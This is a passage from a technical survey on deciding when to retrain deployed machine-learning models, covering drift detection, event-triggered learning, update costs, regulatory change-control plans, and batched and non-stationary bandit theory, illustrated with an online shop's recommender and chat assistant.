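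Sequential tests don't have to assume a known distribution either. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) covers observations within fixed limits, such as star ratings. It replaces D with the evidence against whichever pre-change distribution is hardest to distinguish from the new one, and proves a matching bound on the detection delay.

### Comparing a model with its own forecast

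All these triggers need a normal error rate, and an update can change what is normal. *Event-triggered learning* takes the expected performance from the current model. Solowjow, Baumann and colleagues (2018), in *Event-triggered Learning for Resource-efficient Networked Control*, developed it for a sensor that reports on a machine to a distant receiver. The receiver predicts the machine's state with a model. The sensor runs the same model, and sends a correction whenever the prediction is wrong by more than a set amount. Even a perfect model needs some corrections because the machine is subject to random disturbances, but simulating the model shows how often it should need them. Relearning starts when

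|average of the last n gaps between corrections − expected gap| ≥ κ, with κ = τ√(ln(2/α)/2n)

where τ is the longest gap allowed and α is the false-alarm probability for one check. The formula for κ comes from Hoeffding's inequality.

In *Event-triggered Learning*, Solowjow and Trimpe (2019) simulated a system that keeps 90% of its deviation from one step to the next, with a model that assumed 80%. The model predicted an average of 28.6 steps between corrections, but the first 300 corrections took 4,961 steps, an average of 16.5. The difference of 12.1 steps exceeded the threshold κ, which was about 7.8 with α = 0.05 and τ = 100, so the trigger fired. After they gave the model the true value, corrections became less frequent. In the 2018 paper, the method also worked on a physical cart that balances a pole. After the researchers added weights to the pole, corrections came more often than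 the model predicted. The trigger fired once this had lasted two minutes, and after relearning, the predicted and observed intervals between corrections matched again.

Comparing the actual click rate with the model's own prediction would help a shop that retrains whenever its click rate is below 4%, even though a new competitor has made 4% unreachable. A recommender trained on recent data would predict a click rate of 3.5%, and the trigger would not fire again while the actual rate stayed near that. The comparison depends on the model predicting its own results well, which many neural networks don't do. Franck and colleagues found that an image classifier's stated probabilities were far too close to 0 and 1. They corrected the probabilities using test images, then ran a CUSUM test on the match between later predictions and outcomes. Their method needs only the predictions and outcomes, so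 the shop could use it on a rented recommender without access to the weights.

A bad model can also produce the expected average gap. Solowjow and Trimpe constructed one whose errors about the system's stability and noise cancelled out, so the average gap was almost exactly as predicted. Comparing the whole distribution of gaps with the predicted one revealed the problem, and the correct model needed only half as many corrections. Frequent corrections do not always mean a bad model, either. In another simulation, the sensor had only noisy partial measurements, and a better model led to more corrections because it tracked the machine more closely.

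Beuchert, Solowjow and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Event-triggered Learning for Cyclically Excited Systems*, decided separately whether to update a model and how much to update it. They worked with a sensor on a walking person's foot. When the trigger fires, the sensor first adjusts a few numbers, such as stride length, and sends a whole new model only if the adjusted one still fits badly. The trigger condition must hold for a minimum time, so a stumble doesn't start an update. The method cut communication by 70% on about half an hour of recorded walking.

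*Event-triggered Learning for Linear Quadratic Control* (Schlüter, Solowjow and Trimpe, 2019) uses measured performance directly to decide when to relearn a model. A linear quadratic controller keeps a system near a target while minimising a cost, the sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. The model implies a distribution for the cost over the last N steps, and relearning starts when the measured cost falls outside its likely range. A cost below that range also triggers relearning, since it too shows that the model is wrong.

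Schlüter and colleagues compared two ways to set that range. The first uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires independent observations, but costs at neighbouring times are related. To detect changes in their simulations with this version, they had to leave 60 steps unused between samples of 60 steps and accept a nominal false-alarm probability of 25%. The second, based on a Chernoff bound, accounts for the dependence and worked with 200 consecutive steps and a probability of 1%. Ratings are related too, because a late delivery van can produce twenty angry conversations in an afternoon. The shop's 5,800 ratings then contain less information than the formula assumes.

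### Who rates, and what they were shown

More ratings reduce noise but don't make the raters representative of all users. Suppose 90% of the assistant's users are satisfied, and that 0.8% of satisfied users leave a rating, compared with 1.8% of dissatisfied ones. The ratings then show 80% satisfaction. A trigger can still work if this gap stays constant. But if a redesign makes the thumbs-down button easier to find, and 2.15% of dissatisfied users now press it, measured satisfaction falls to 77% although the assistant is as good as before. Measured satisfaction can also rise when a model gets worse, if dissatisfied users leave. At the original rating rates, losing half of them would raise it from 80% to 89%.

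Users also react only to what the model shows them. If the recommender stops showing sandals in October, the shop gets no clicks on sandals, and in April it can't tell from its click rate that visitors want them again. The rate may even stay high, because people still click on the boots. To detect such a change, the shop has to show some products that the model ranks low and accept fewer clicks on them. Feedback can also arrive late, because some visitors don't buy right away, and a competitor may leave false ratings.

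Implicit feedback covers far more users than thumbs do. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that what users type next is a noisy training signal, but noise matters less for a trigger that averages thousands of conversations. Suppose a program reads every conversation, recognises 70% of dissatisfied users, and wrongly flags 10% of satisfied ones. The three-point fall shrinks to 1.8 points in its output, and the shop needs about 17,000 conversations per window to detect it, compared with 580,000 using thumbs alone. The lower figure holds only if the program's error rates stay constant, and a change in how customers write could alter them.

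### Changes that do no harm

An operator with no usable feedback can monitor the inputs. One detector, D3, trains a classifier to tell recent inputs from older ones, and reports drift when the classifier succeeds. Such tests can run without labels and before users react, but they detect changes in the inputs, known as *virtual drift*, rather than concept drift.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) considers systems such as fraud detection, where operators may wait one to six months for outcomes. It notes that tests on a model's inputs can't distinguish harmless changes from those that make the model perform worse. These tests can also miss harmful changes. If a shop changes its returns policy but the same customers ask its assistant the same questions, the inputs look normal even though the answers are now wrong.

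Some recent methods estimate the error itself. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, a second model learns to predict how wrong the main one is likely to be. The test tracks how often the predicted error is high and raises an alarm if that share increases significantly, so a harmless change in the inputs should not set it off. But the second model, like the main one, learns from old data, so if the returns policy changes, it will keep predicting a small error for answers that used to be right.

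Catching that kind of change takes at least a few true labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines them with many predicted ones, and limits the probability of a false alarm while it monitors for an excessive rise in error. The underlying estimate is

error = average predicted error over all cases + average of (true − predicted) over the labelled cases

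The second term corrects the predictions, even when they have become systematically wrong. The number of ratings this saves depends on how accurate the predictor is. The program that recognises 70% of dissatisfied users is wrong in 14% of conversations, and the shop would still need almost nine tenths as many ratings with it as without it. A program that was wrong in only 2.6% of conversations would cut the number to about a sixth.

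The correction works only if the labelled cases are a fair sample of all cases, and the conversations that customers choose to rate are not a fair sample. The shop could instead pay staff to judge randomly chosen conversations. With the more accurate program, about 1,000 judgements out of 100,000 conversations would give the same precision as 5,800 ratings, and the shop would fill its window in five days instead of 29.

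## When is an update worth its cost?

Even if a trigger correctly detects that satisfaction with the shop's chat assistant has fallen from 80% to 77%, an update may not be worth its cost. At 20,000 conversations a day, a fall of three points means 600 more dissatisfied customers a day. If each of them costs the shop 50 cents, the shop loses €300 a day. An update that costs €3,000 and reverses the fall pays for itself in ten days, but the shop won't recover that cost if customers' questions change again within a week and the benefit ends. The shop therefore needs to estimate the cost of an update, the cost of each dissatisfied customer, and how long the benefit will last.

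### What an update costs

Computation is the easiest part of an update's cost to measure. *RCCDA* (Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues, 2025) reports that updates of five training steps to an image classifier with 11 million weights each took 2.2 seconds and 627 joules, about what a ten-watt lamp uses in a minute. Fully retraining a large model takes far more, but even then computation may not be the main expense. Regol and colleagues also count the work of the specialists who collect and clean the data and who deploy and maintain the model, and they note that releasing a new model is generally riskier than keeping the old one. Testing takes about the same effort whether the weights have changed a little or a lot, which favours a few large updates over many small ones.

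Updates also burden users, who have to relearn where the model makes mistakes. Suppose the shop's staff have learned that the assistant often gets customs duties wrong, so they check those answers. An update fixes customs duties but introduces a few mistakes about returns. The assistant now makes fewer errors, but more of them may reach customers until the staff learn to check answers about returns. The assistant's error rate doesn't measure this effect, so an operator who wants to account for it has to count it separately against each update.

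### Approval in advance

In some industries a regulator has to approve the new model. A US manufacturer of medical devices generally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which would make frequent retraining impractical. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers obtain approval for future changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan for a device that uses AI list the planned changes, describe how the manufacturer will retrain and test the model and what results it must reach, and assess the benefits and risks. An update that follows the authorised plan needs no new submission, only an entry in the manufacturer's own quality records. The 2025 edition keeps this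 approach.

The plan should state how often the manufacturer expects to update, which can range from once a year or less to continuously. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the law firm Ballard Spahr's summary of the 2025 edition, the plan should also state what triggers retraining and when the manufacturer will return to an earlier version. Retraining can therefore be periodic or event-triggered, provided the manufacturer sets the rule beforehand. The FDA will also consider updates that software releases without human review, and suggests that manufacturers define how extensive these updates can be.

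If a manufacturer releases a retrained model that misses the performance criteria agreed in its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission, so a manufacturer that finds its retraining trigger too sensitive may have to file one to adjust it.

In effect, the manufacturer pays a large fixed cost once and a much lower cost for each update the plan covers. The lower cost is not negligible, because the FDA wants test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from different sites, and it expects manufacturers to tell users about changes and train them where appropriate.

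The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market and a new one after any substantial modification. For systems that keep learning in use, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally set to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months. An online shop's product recommender needs neither kind of approval.

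### Putting updates and errors on one scale

In choosing at each step whether to retrain, Regol and colleagues aim to minimise

total cost = α × (number of retrainings) + sum over all steps of the error rate of the model in service

where α = c/(eN). Here c is the cost of one retraining, e the cost of one error, and N the number of predictions per step. For the chat assistant, with daily steps, α is 3,000/(0.5 × 20,000) = 0.3. A retraining is worthwhile if it lowers the summed error rate by more than 0.3, for instance by three points for more than ten days or by one point for more than thirty. The formula counts errors in full, including those that even a brand-new model would make.

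A rough calculation is sometimes enough to rule out retraining. Let α be the cost of one retraining, measured on the same scale as error, L the most that one step's fresher data can change a model's error rate, and T the number of steps ahead that the operator cares about. Regol and colleagues prove that the best schedule contains at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. With T = 8 and L = 0.01, retraining is never worthwhile if α is above 0.49. The bound is loose, however. On one artificial dataset it ruled out retraining only when α was above 0.96, although in hindsight retraining was not worthwhile above about 0.5. L is also hard to know in advance, and for that test Regol and colleagues used the largest change they had observed.

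When a model's error follows a random walk, a formula gives the best interval between updates. The error of a real model doesn't follow a known process like this, so the operator has to estimate the benefit of each update.

### CARA: estimating staleness from similar cases

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, observe that a change in the data matters only if it affects the cases the model has to handle. They give the example of an estate agent whose clients ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio flats change, a drift detector may fire, but retraining would hardly improve the answers clients get.

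For each new case, CARA measures how often the current model is wrong on recent labelled examples, giving more weight to those most similar to the case. It then does the same with the examples the model was trained on. The staleness cost is the increase in this weighted error rate from the training examples to the recent ones, summed over all new cases. The operator sets the retraining cost in the same units. For example, if training takes five seconds and the operator sets its cost at 150 wrong predictions, each second of training counts as 30 wrong predictions.

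CARA has three variants. The first retrains when the current staleness cost passes a threshold, the second when the staleness cost accumulated since the last retraining passes a threshold, and the third at a fixed interval. For each variant, the operator replays stored data to find the threshold or interval that would have given the lowest overall cost, then keeps using that value.

On a dataset of Australian electricity prices, averaged over a range of retraining costs, CARA's threshold variant retrained 2.4 times and its cost was 8% above the lowest possible. The ADWIN detector, which ignores retraining costs, retrained 20 times and its cost was 286% above the lowest possible. This comparison favours CARA because it measures cost using CARA's own estimate of staleness. ADWIN's predictions were more accurate, at 72% against 68%, and at 80% against 66% on a dataset of forest types. The fixed-interval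 variant did about as well as the others on flight delays and did best on an artificial dataset whose pattern reversed every ten steps.

CARA's main weakness is that it sets the staleness cost of a newly trained model to zero. If a task becomes harder for every model, CARA counts the whole increase in error as something retraining would remove.

### UPF: forecasting both models

Regol and colleagues avoid this by also forecasting how well the retrained model would do. Their method, UPF (Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster), works as follows:

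1. The operator takes a few past models and measures the error of each on data from later steps. In the main experiments, seven past steps gave 21 such measurements.
2. A linear regression learns to predict the error from four inputs: when the model was trained, when it is used, the gap between the two, and how far the average inputs moved between the two latest datasets.
3. Each prediction becomes a probability distribution between 0 and 1, since the forecast may be wrong.
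4. UPF adds up the total cost to the end of the period for two options. Retraining now costs α plus the forecast errors of the new model. Keeping the old model costs only its forecast errors. Both totals include the later retrainings that the same rule would choose.
5. UPF compares the 95% quantiles of the two totals, the levels that each should exceed only one time in 20, and retrains if the one for retraining is lower.
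6. After each step, the new measurements go into the regression, and the process starts again.

Using the 95% quantile means choosing the option whose bad outcomes are less bad. It did better than the median on five of six datasets and slightly worse on the sixth, electricity prices, but the difference was always below 5%. One likely reason the difference was small is that UPF gives all its forecasts the same spread, which makes the two options about equally uncertain.

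In the electricity test, models predicted whether the price would rise or fall. The test had eight steps of 2,000 records each, and Regol and colleagues averaged ten runs on different stretches of the data. They included a version of CARA adapted to their objective. They also computed the optimal retraining schedule in hindsight, given knowledge of all future errors.

| Method | Retrainings at α = 0.1 | Cost | Retrainings at α = 0.9 | Cost |
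|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPF | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| CARA, threshold | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| CARA, fixed interval | 1.0 | 2.54 | 1.0 | 3.34 |
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| Hindsight optimum | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

When an update cost 0.1, UPF did better than the other methods but retrained too rarely. The optimum retrained about three more times, which added 0.31 in update costs and saved about 0.62 in errors. When an update cost 0.9, the best policy was never to retrain, and UPF almost always chose it. The near-tie of 2.69 and 2.68 deserves little weight, because CARA's threshold variant and the optimum both never retrained, yet their costs differ by 0.10, so gaps of that size probably reflect noise. The clearer result is that UPF responded to the cost of an update, while ADWIN retrained once on average at either cost.

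UPF relies on errors following a pattern that a regression can learn. On a dataset of video-game reviews, where errors were less regular, UPF retrained about as often as the optimum but at the wrong times. When the retraining cost was low on that dataset, it did worse than methods that retrained more. But poor forecasts didn't always raise the cost much. When Regol and colleagues deliberately used a worse regression and fed it noisy data, the cost rose by 2% on electricity prices and 9% on an artificial dataset with concept drift.

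### RCCDA: spending from a budget

Many operators can't say what an error costs but know how much computing time they have. Piaseczny and colleagues designed RCCDA (Resource-Constrained Concept Drift Adaptation) for them. The operator sets an update budget b, the average amount to spend per step, and the method keeps a running debt Q. An update that costs c adds c to the debt, and every step pays off b, but the debt never falls below zero:

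new Q = max(0, Q + c − b) after an update, and max(0, Q − b) otherwise

The model updates when

V × expected gain ≥ cQ + c²/2 − bc

where the gain is a reduction in the model's loss (a measure of its error) and V is a constant that sets how much weight this gets relative to the budget. The right-hand side is a bar that rises with the debt.

Suppose an update costs 1 and the budget is 0.1 per step, enough for one update every ten steps. The bar is then Q + 0.4, where Q is the debt. With no debt the bar is 0.4, so even a modest gain justifies an update. The update leaves a debt of 0.9, which raises the bar to 1.3. The debt then falls by 0.1 per step, so the bar returns to 0.4 after nine steps. If something drastic happens straight after the first update, the model can update again as long as the expected gain clears 1.3, but the bar then rises to 2.2 and takes 18 steps to come down. A minimum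 interval of ten steps would have forbidden the second update. The bar never falls below 0.4, however long the model goes without an update. After a hundred steps without one, the bar is still 0.4 and the operator has left ten updates' worth of budget unspent.

Debt limits overspending even when the gain is poorly estimated. If the left-hand side never exceeds 10, no update can start once the debt is above 9.6, so the debt never exceeds 10.5. Over 250 steps, the model can therefore make at most 35 updates, ten more than the budget of 25. Piaseczny and colleagues prove a more general bound on the average overspend per step, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps, but their proof assumes the gain is known exactly.

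Nobody has that knowledge, because the true gain depends on future data and on the next decision. In their experiments, Piaseczny and colleagues replaced it with

expected gain = K₁ × (current loss − lowest loss so far) + K₂ × (current loss − previous loss)

The first term is large when the model used to perform much better than it does now, and the second is large when its performance is falling quickly. Neither term measures whether an update would help. If the task has become permanently harder, the first term stays high and the model keeps updating as fast as its debt allows. The budget limits the number of wasted updates but doesn't prevent them.

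The main experiments used image classifiers that started with one kind of image, such as photographs, while other kinds, such as sketches and cartoons, gradually or suddenly replaced it. Each run lasted 250 steps, with a budget of one update per ten steps. The rivals were updating at fixed intervals, updating at random, and two simple triggers that also had to stay within the budget. One fired after three successive rises in the loss, and the other when the loss exceeded its recent maximum by 10%. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, on PACS, a set of pictures of objects such as dogs and guitars:

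| Rule | Sudden change at set times | Slow change | Waves of change | Sudden change at random times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCCDA | 72.8 | 72.0 | 67.0 | 73.0 |
| Fixed interval | 65.1 | 65.5 | 61.0 | 55.3 |
| Random | 64.0 | 65.3 | 61.8 | 60.8 |
| Three rises in a row | 59.1 | 66.2 | 58.3 | 53.1 |
| 10% above recent maximum | 67.4 | 71.7 | 54.5 | 58.4 |

RCCDA's lead over fixed intervals was largest, at almost 18 points, when sudden changes came at random times. It was only 1.5 points with waves of change on a dataset of handwritten digits, and 1.4 points on customer reviews, where a model trained on one kind of product already did fairly well on the others. The simple triggers often did worse than fixed intervals. The one that required a new maximum did not update the model during slow declines when an update would have helped, and the one that required three rises often left much of its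 budget unused.

These results probably overstate how well RCCDA performs. Piaseczny and colleagues chose K₁ and K₂ separately for each dataset, pattern of change and budget, while the two simple triggers kept the same settings throughout. The best K₁ for sudden changes on PACS ranged from 0.06 with a budget of one update per 50 steps to 14 with a budget of three updates per ten steps. An operator can't tune the constants to a pattern of change that hasn't happened yet. Random errors of about 30% in the measured loss lowered RCCDA's accuracy only from 79.4% to 77.4%, though the researchers retuned the constants for this test too.

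### What the operator must know in advance

| Method | The operator sets | Past records | Needed at each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARA | price of an update, measure of similarity | stored data to replay (25 batches in the tests) | new labelled examples and the cases to handle |
| UPF | α, number of steps ahead | errors of several past models on later data | labelled data from the steps so far |
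| RCCDA | cost per update, budget, V, K₁ and K₂ | none for the rule itself, but tuning needs some | the current loss on labelled data |

All three need labels, so late and unrepresentative feedback affects them too. UPF can work with a short history. When Regol and colleagues cut the past record from seven steps to two, UPF had the lowest cost on five of six datasets, and on one of them CARA's threshold variant had more than twice UPF's cost. CARA fixes its threshold at the start, whereas UPF keeps learning from each new measurement.

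The hardest number to supply is α, because it includes the price of an error, such as what a shop loses when its assistant annoys a customer. Regol and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong α on the video-game reviews and found that it had to be far off before the total cost rose by more than 1%. Overestimating α did more harm than underestimating it. These results are weak evidence for other settings, since the choice of method mattered little on this dataset. Even the most expensive drift detector cost only 11% more than UPF.

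The random-walk model gives some independent reason not to worry about small mistakes. Its best interval grows with the square root of the update's cost, so misjudging that cost by a factor of two in either direction adds only about 6% to the total cost. A factor of four adds 25%, and a factor of ten adds 74%. The shop's guess of 50 cents per dissatisfied customer is good enough if the true figure is 30 cents or a euro, but not if it is €5.

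A budget limits updates but doesn't determine when one is worthwhile. RCCDA tends to use its full budget, so a budget that is too generous leads to updates that barely help, and one that is too tight leaves the model stale when further updates would have been worthwhile. The operator still needs an estimate of α to tell whether the budget is too generous or too tight.

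## How few updates can an online learner make?

An operator can judge whether an update is worthwhile only with records of how past models performed as they aged. Theorists of online learning have studied the simpler question of how many updates a learner needs before further ones stop helping. They can answer it without such records, but only for idealised problems.

*Online learning* means making decisions one after another and learning from the results. In a *bandit problem*, the learner sees a result only for the option it chose. Suppose the online shop has two banners for its home page, one with a tent and one with boots, and shows one of them to each visitor. If a visitor sees the tent and doesn't click, the shop never finds out whether she would have clicked on the boots. To learn which banner is better, it has to show both for a while, and each time it shows the worse one it loses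 some clicks on average.

*Regret* is the sum of these losses:

regret after T rounds = sum over all rounds of (μ* − μ of the option chosen)

Here μ is an option's average reward and μ* is the highest μ available. If the banners have click rates of 5% and 4%, and the shop shows the worse one to 100,000 of its million visitors, its regret is 1,000 clicks.

A learner that updates after every visitor can keep its regret over T visitors to the order of √T, even in the hardest case, where the difference between the banners is too small to notice quickly but large enough to matter. For a million visitors, √T is 1,000. Such formulas leave out constants and usually logarithms, so they are good for comparing rules but don't predict how many clicks a real shop would lose.

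### A few well-placed updates

*Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) studies a learner that sees its results only at the end of each batch of rounds, as in a clinical trial. With M batches, it can update M − 1 times. The method compares two options by showing them equally often during a batch and then testing whether one is clearly ahead. If so, it shows only that one from then on. If neither is clearly ahead before the last batch, it picks the one with the higher average, because the last batch's results will arrive too late to use.

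The batches should get longer, for a reason that takes only a little arithmetic. After t visitors, the shop can tell the banners apart if their click rates differ by more than about 1/√t. If it still can't, the worse banner costs at most about 1/√t clicks per visitor, so waiting until visitor t′ for the next update costs at most t′/√t. To hold every batch to the same loss a, the shop should set t′ = a√t, starting with a first batch of a visitors. For a million visitors, this gives:

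| Updates | After visitor number | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2,700 and 139,000 | 2,700 |
| 3 | 1,600, 63,000 and 398,000 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 1,250, 44,000, 263,000 and 641,000 | 1,250 |
| One per visitor | – | 1,000 |

Three or four updates do almost as well as a million. With M batches and T visitors, the regret is T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))), which comes close to √T once M is about log log T. Going from a million visitors to a million million adds only one batch to that number. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to K options, which multiplies the regret by √K, and proves that no schedule can do better apart from logarithmic factors.

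Equal intervals are a poor choice. With five equal batches, the shop shows the worse banner to 100,000 of its first 200,000 visitors. If the banners' click rates differ by ten percentage points, the shop loses 10,000 clicks, even if the difference was obvious within the first thousand visitors. Perchet and colleagues compared their schedule with UCB2, an established method that updates far more often. In simulations with normally distributed rewards and 10,000 to 40,000 rounds, their schedule had lower regret with five batches than UCB2 had with roughly 50. UCB2 generally did better in the other simulations, except when the rewards had many extreme values.

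Gao and colleagues also let the learner set the length of each batch at its start, using all results so far, as self-triggered retraining does. This can't improve on the best fixed schedule by more than a factor of M², which doesn't grow with T, and they left open whether it improves on that schedule at all. More updates do help when the options differ enough that regret could stay well below √T. Getting the full benefit then takes about log T batches (14 for a million visitors), with each batch longer than the last by a constant factor.

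### Updating when there is enough new information

A recommender chooses for each visitor separately. A *linear contextual bandit* describes every pairing of a visitor and a product by d numbers, called the context, and assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner has to find the d weights. In *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2011), Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári proposed a trigger for this problem. It uses the information matrix

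V = λI + sum of x·xᵀ over all contexts x chosen so far

where I is the identity matrix and λ a small positive constant. The determinant of V is a single number that grows as the learner becomes more certain of the weights. The learner updates whenever this determinant has grown by a set factor, for instance doubled, since the last update.

Suppose λ = 1 and each of the d numbers stands for one product category, equal to 1 for products in that category and 0 for the rest. The determinant is then the product of (1 + number of times shown) over all categories. If the shop has shown tents 100,000 times and cameras never, doubling the determinant takes about 100,000 more displays of tents but only one of a camera. This trigger therefore responds much less to repeated displays than to unfamiliar ones, whereas a trigger based on the amount of data would count both equally.

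The determinant can't double often. *Improved Regret for Differentially Private Exploration in Linear MDP* (2022) shows that if no context is longer than 1, the determinant is at most (λ + T/d)^d after T rounds. With d = 10, λ = 1 and a million rounds, that is about 10⁵⁰, so there are at most 166 doublings. In general, the number of updates is on the order of d log T. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved that updating only at doublings raises the main term of their regret bound by a factor of √2, or 41%. In their simulation with two dimensions and 10,000 rounds, the regret was similar to updating every round, with about 350 times less computation.

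*Rarely-switching linear bandits* (2019) simulated the triggered rules alongside a fixed schedule meant to roughly match them. By the end, the schedule had made more policy changes than the triggered rules and still had higher regret. The determinant trigger remains in use. For example, *Bellman-Centric Learning* (2026) applies it to problems where earlier actions affect later rewards.

The determinant depends on what the shop has shown, not on whether anyone clicked, so it can't detect drift. If visitors suddenly stopped clicking on tents, the determinant would grow just as slowly as before.

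### When a schedule needs far more updates

Whether the trigger saves anything over a schedule depends on the order in which contexts arrive. Han, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Batch Learning in Finite-Action Linear Contextual Bandits*, compared two extremes. In one, the contexts are independent random draws from a fixed normal distribution. In the other, an adversary picks them to make learning as hard as possible. Ruan, Yang and Zhou (2020), in *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design*, extended the random case to other distributions and worked out how many updates a trigger needs. For a million rounds and d = 10, these are the numbers that keep regret at the order achieved by updating every round:

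| Contexts | Fixed schedule | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Random | log log T (3 or 4) | log log T (3 or 4) |
| Adversarial | between √T and √(dT) (1,000 to 3,200) | about d log T (140) |

The adversary waits for a batch to begin and then sends only contexts that have nothing in common with earlier ones. In the shop, everyone who visits during that batch wants a camera, and the shop has never sold cameras. A learner on a fixed schedule has to guess until the batch ends, so its loss is proportional to the length of the batch. The longest batch does the most harm, so the best schedule has equal intervals, unlike the best schedule for the two banners. A learner that updates on a trigger can respond after the first few camera customers.

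The difference also grows with the number of rounds. Over a hundred million rounds, √T rises tenfold to 10,000, while the maximum number of doublings rises only from 166 to 232. Ruan and colleagues proved that no trigger can work with many fewer than d log T updates. They also found that when the learner has few products to choose from, the lowest achievable regret is smaller, but their method for reaching it needs more updates, about d log d log T. Over a million rounds, that is around 320, still well below √T, which is 1,000.

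Real visitors fall between random draws and adversaries. A shop whose customers this month resemble last month's is close to the first row, so it can use a schedule with growing intervals. A shop that keeps adding departments or entering new countries is closer to the second. This agrees with the control-theory results, where a trigger helped most when the timing of change was hard to predict.

### Restarting when the world changes

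All these results assume that the click rates, or the weights behind them, stay constant. If they change, the learner also has to decide when to discard old data. Most methods for this problem update after every round, so they don't reduce the number of updates. Their schedules and triggers control *restarts*, in which the learner discards what it has learned and starts over.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, studied restarts on a schedule. They measured change by the variation V, which adds up, over all rounds, the largest movement in any option's average reward. Ten shifts of ten percentage points give V = 1. If the learner restarts every n rounds, learning afresh costs about √n each time, or T/√n in total. Data from before a change mislead the learner until the next restart, which costs about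 nV in total. The sum

T/√n + nV

is smallest when n is about (T/V)^(2/3), and the regret is then of the order V^(1/3)T^(2/3). Besbes and colleagues proved that no method can do better for a given V, apart from a small factor that depends on the number of options. With a million rounds and V = 1, the learner should restart about every 10,000 rounds, and its regret is of the order of 10,000, ten times that of a stable world.

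The operator has to know V to set the interval. With n = 10,000, if it assumes V = 1 when the true value is 8, the two costs are 10,000 and 80,000. The total is 90,000, compared with 40,000 at the right interval of 2,500. If it assumes V = 8 when the true value is 1, the total is 22,500 instead of 20,000. This rough calculation suggests that an operator who is unsure of V should restart too often rather than too rarely.

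A learner that detects changes doesn't need to know V, but if it sees results only for the options it chooses, it has to keep retesting the ones it has rejected. Auer, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Optimal Dynamic Regret for Non-stationary Bandits without Prior Information*, worked out how much retesting is enough. Confirming a change of size 1/4 takes about 16 trials of an option, and confirming one of 1/32 takes about 1,000. Small changes take many trials to find but add little regret if missed, and a change smaller than the gap between an option and the best one can't make that option the best. Their AdSwitch method therefore starts tests at random times, with frequent short tests for large changes and rare long tests for small ones. When a test finds a change, the learner restarts. The regret is of the order √(KST), where K is the number of options and S the number of stable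 periods, and the method doesn't require S as an input.

Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, generalised this with MASTER, which adds change detection to many existing learning algorithms. It runs copies of the algorithm over short periods to detect large changes and over long periods to detect small ones. For most of the problems they considered, its regret is of the order of the smaller of √(ST) and V^(1/3)T^(2/3), and the operator doesn't need to know S or V. Restarting at fixed intervals gives S^(1/3)T^(2/3) at best, even if the operator knows S. With ten stable periods in a million rounds, these rates give about 21,500 for fixed restarts and 3,200 for MASTER. If the change is spread over many small steps, both approaches have regret of the order of V^(1/3)T^(2/3), and the only advantage of detection is that the operator doesn't need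 to know V.

The figure of 3,200 comes from a formula without its constants, which matter a great deal. Gerogiannis (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, proved that MASTER's detector never fires over any practical number of rounds, so MASTER performs much like an algorithm that restarts at random. With constants included, MASTER's regret bound is worse than the largest possible regret until the number of rounds becomes unreasonably large. In simulations, learners that restarted on an alarm from a quickest-change detector, the family of tests that includes CUSUM, consistently did better than MASTER and random restarts. These detectors are also simpler than MASTER, which is good news for operators. According to Suk and Kpotufe (2022), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, only severe changes require a restart, so restarts can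 be rarer than changes.

### Resetting a model that knows its own uncertainty

*Event-triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (Brunzema, von Rohr and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to settings on a continuous scale. Suppose the shop adjusts its minimum order for free delivery each day and records the profit. Bayesian optimisation fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the profit at every possible minimum and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. The shop then tries a minimum where the profit is probably high or still uncertain.

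Their method treats the profit curve as fixed until an observation y contradicts the model. It discards all data when

|y − prediction| > k × (standard deviation of the prediction + standard deviation of the noise)

where k = √(2 ln(π²t²/3δ)), t is the number of observations since the last reset, and δ is the permitted probability of ever raising a false alarm while nothing changes. With δ = 0.1, k is 2.6 at the first observation, 4.8 at the fiftieth and 5.9 at the thousandth. It rises to allow for the repeated checks.

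An earlier method resets at fixed intervals, which the operator calculates from an assumed constant rate of change. Brunzema and colleagues' method doesn't need that assumption, and they report that it did better than the leading alternatives on artificial and real data. They acknowledge that when the rate is known and constant, a model that gradually discounts old data is an efficient choice. Their trigger checks only the value the shop is currently trying, so it misses changes elsewhere on the curve.

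In their setting the curve changes at a steady average rate, so every method's regret grows in proportion to T. Besbes and colleagues found the same whenever V grows in proportion to T, as in a random walk. Rules can then differ only by a constant factor, like the threefold advantage of triggers over schedules in the random-walk comparison. Formulas that leave out constants can't show such an advantage, though it could matter a lot to a shop.

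### What delay adds

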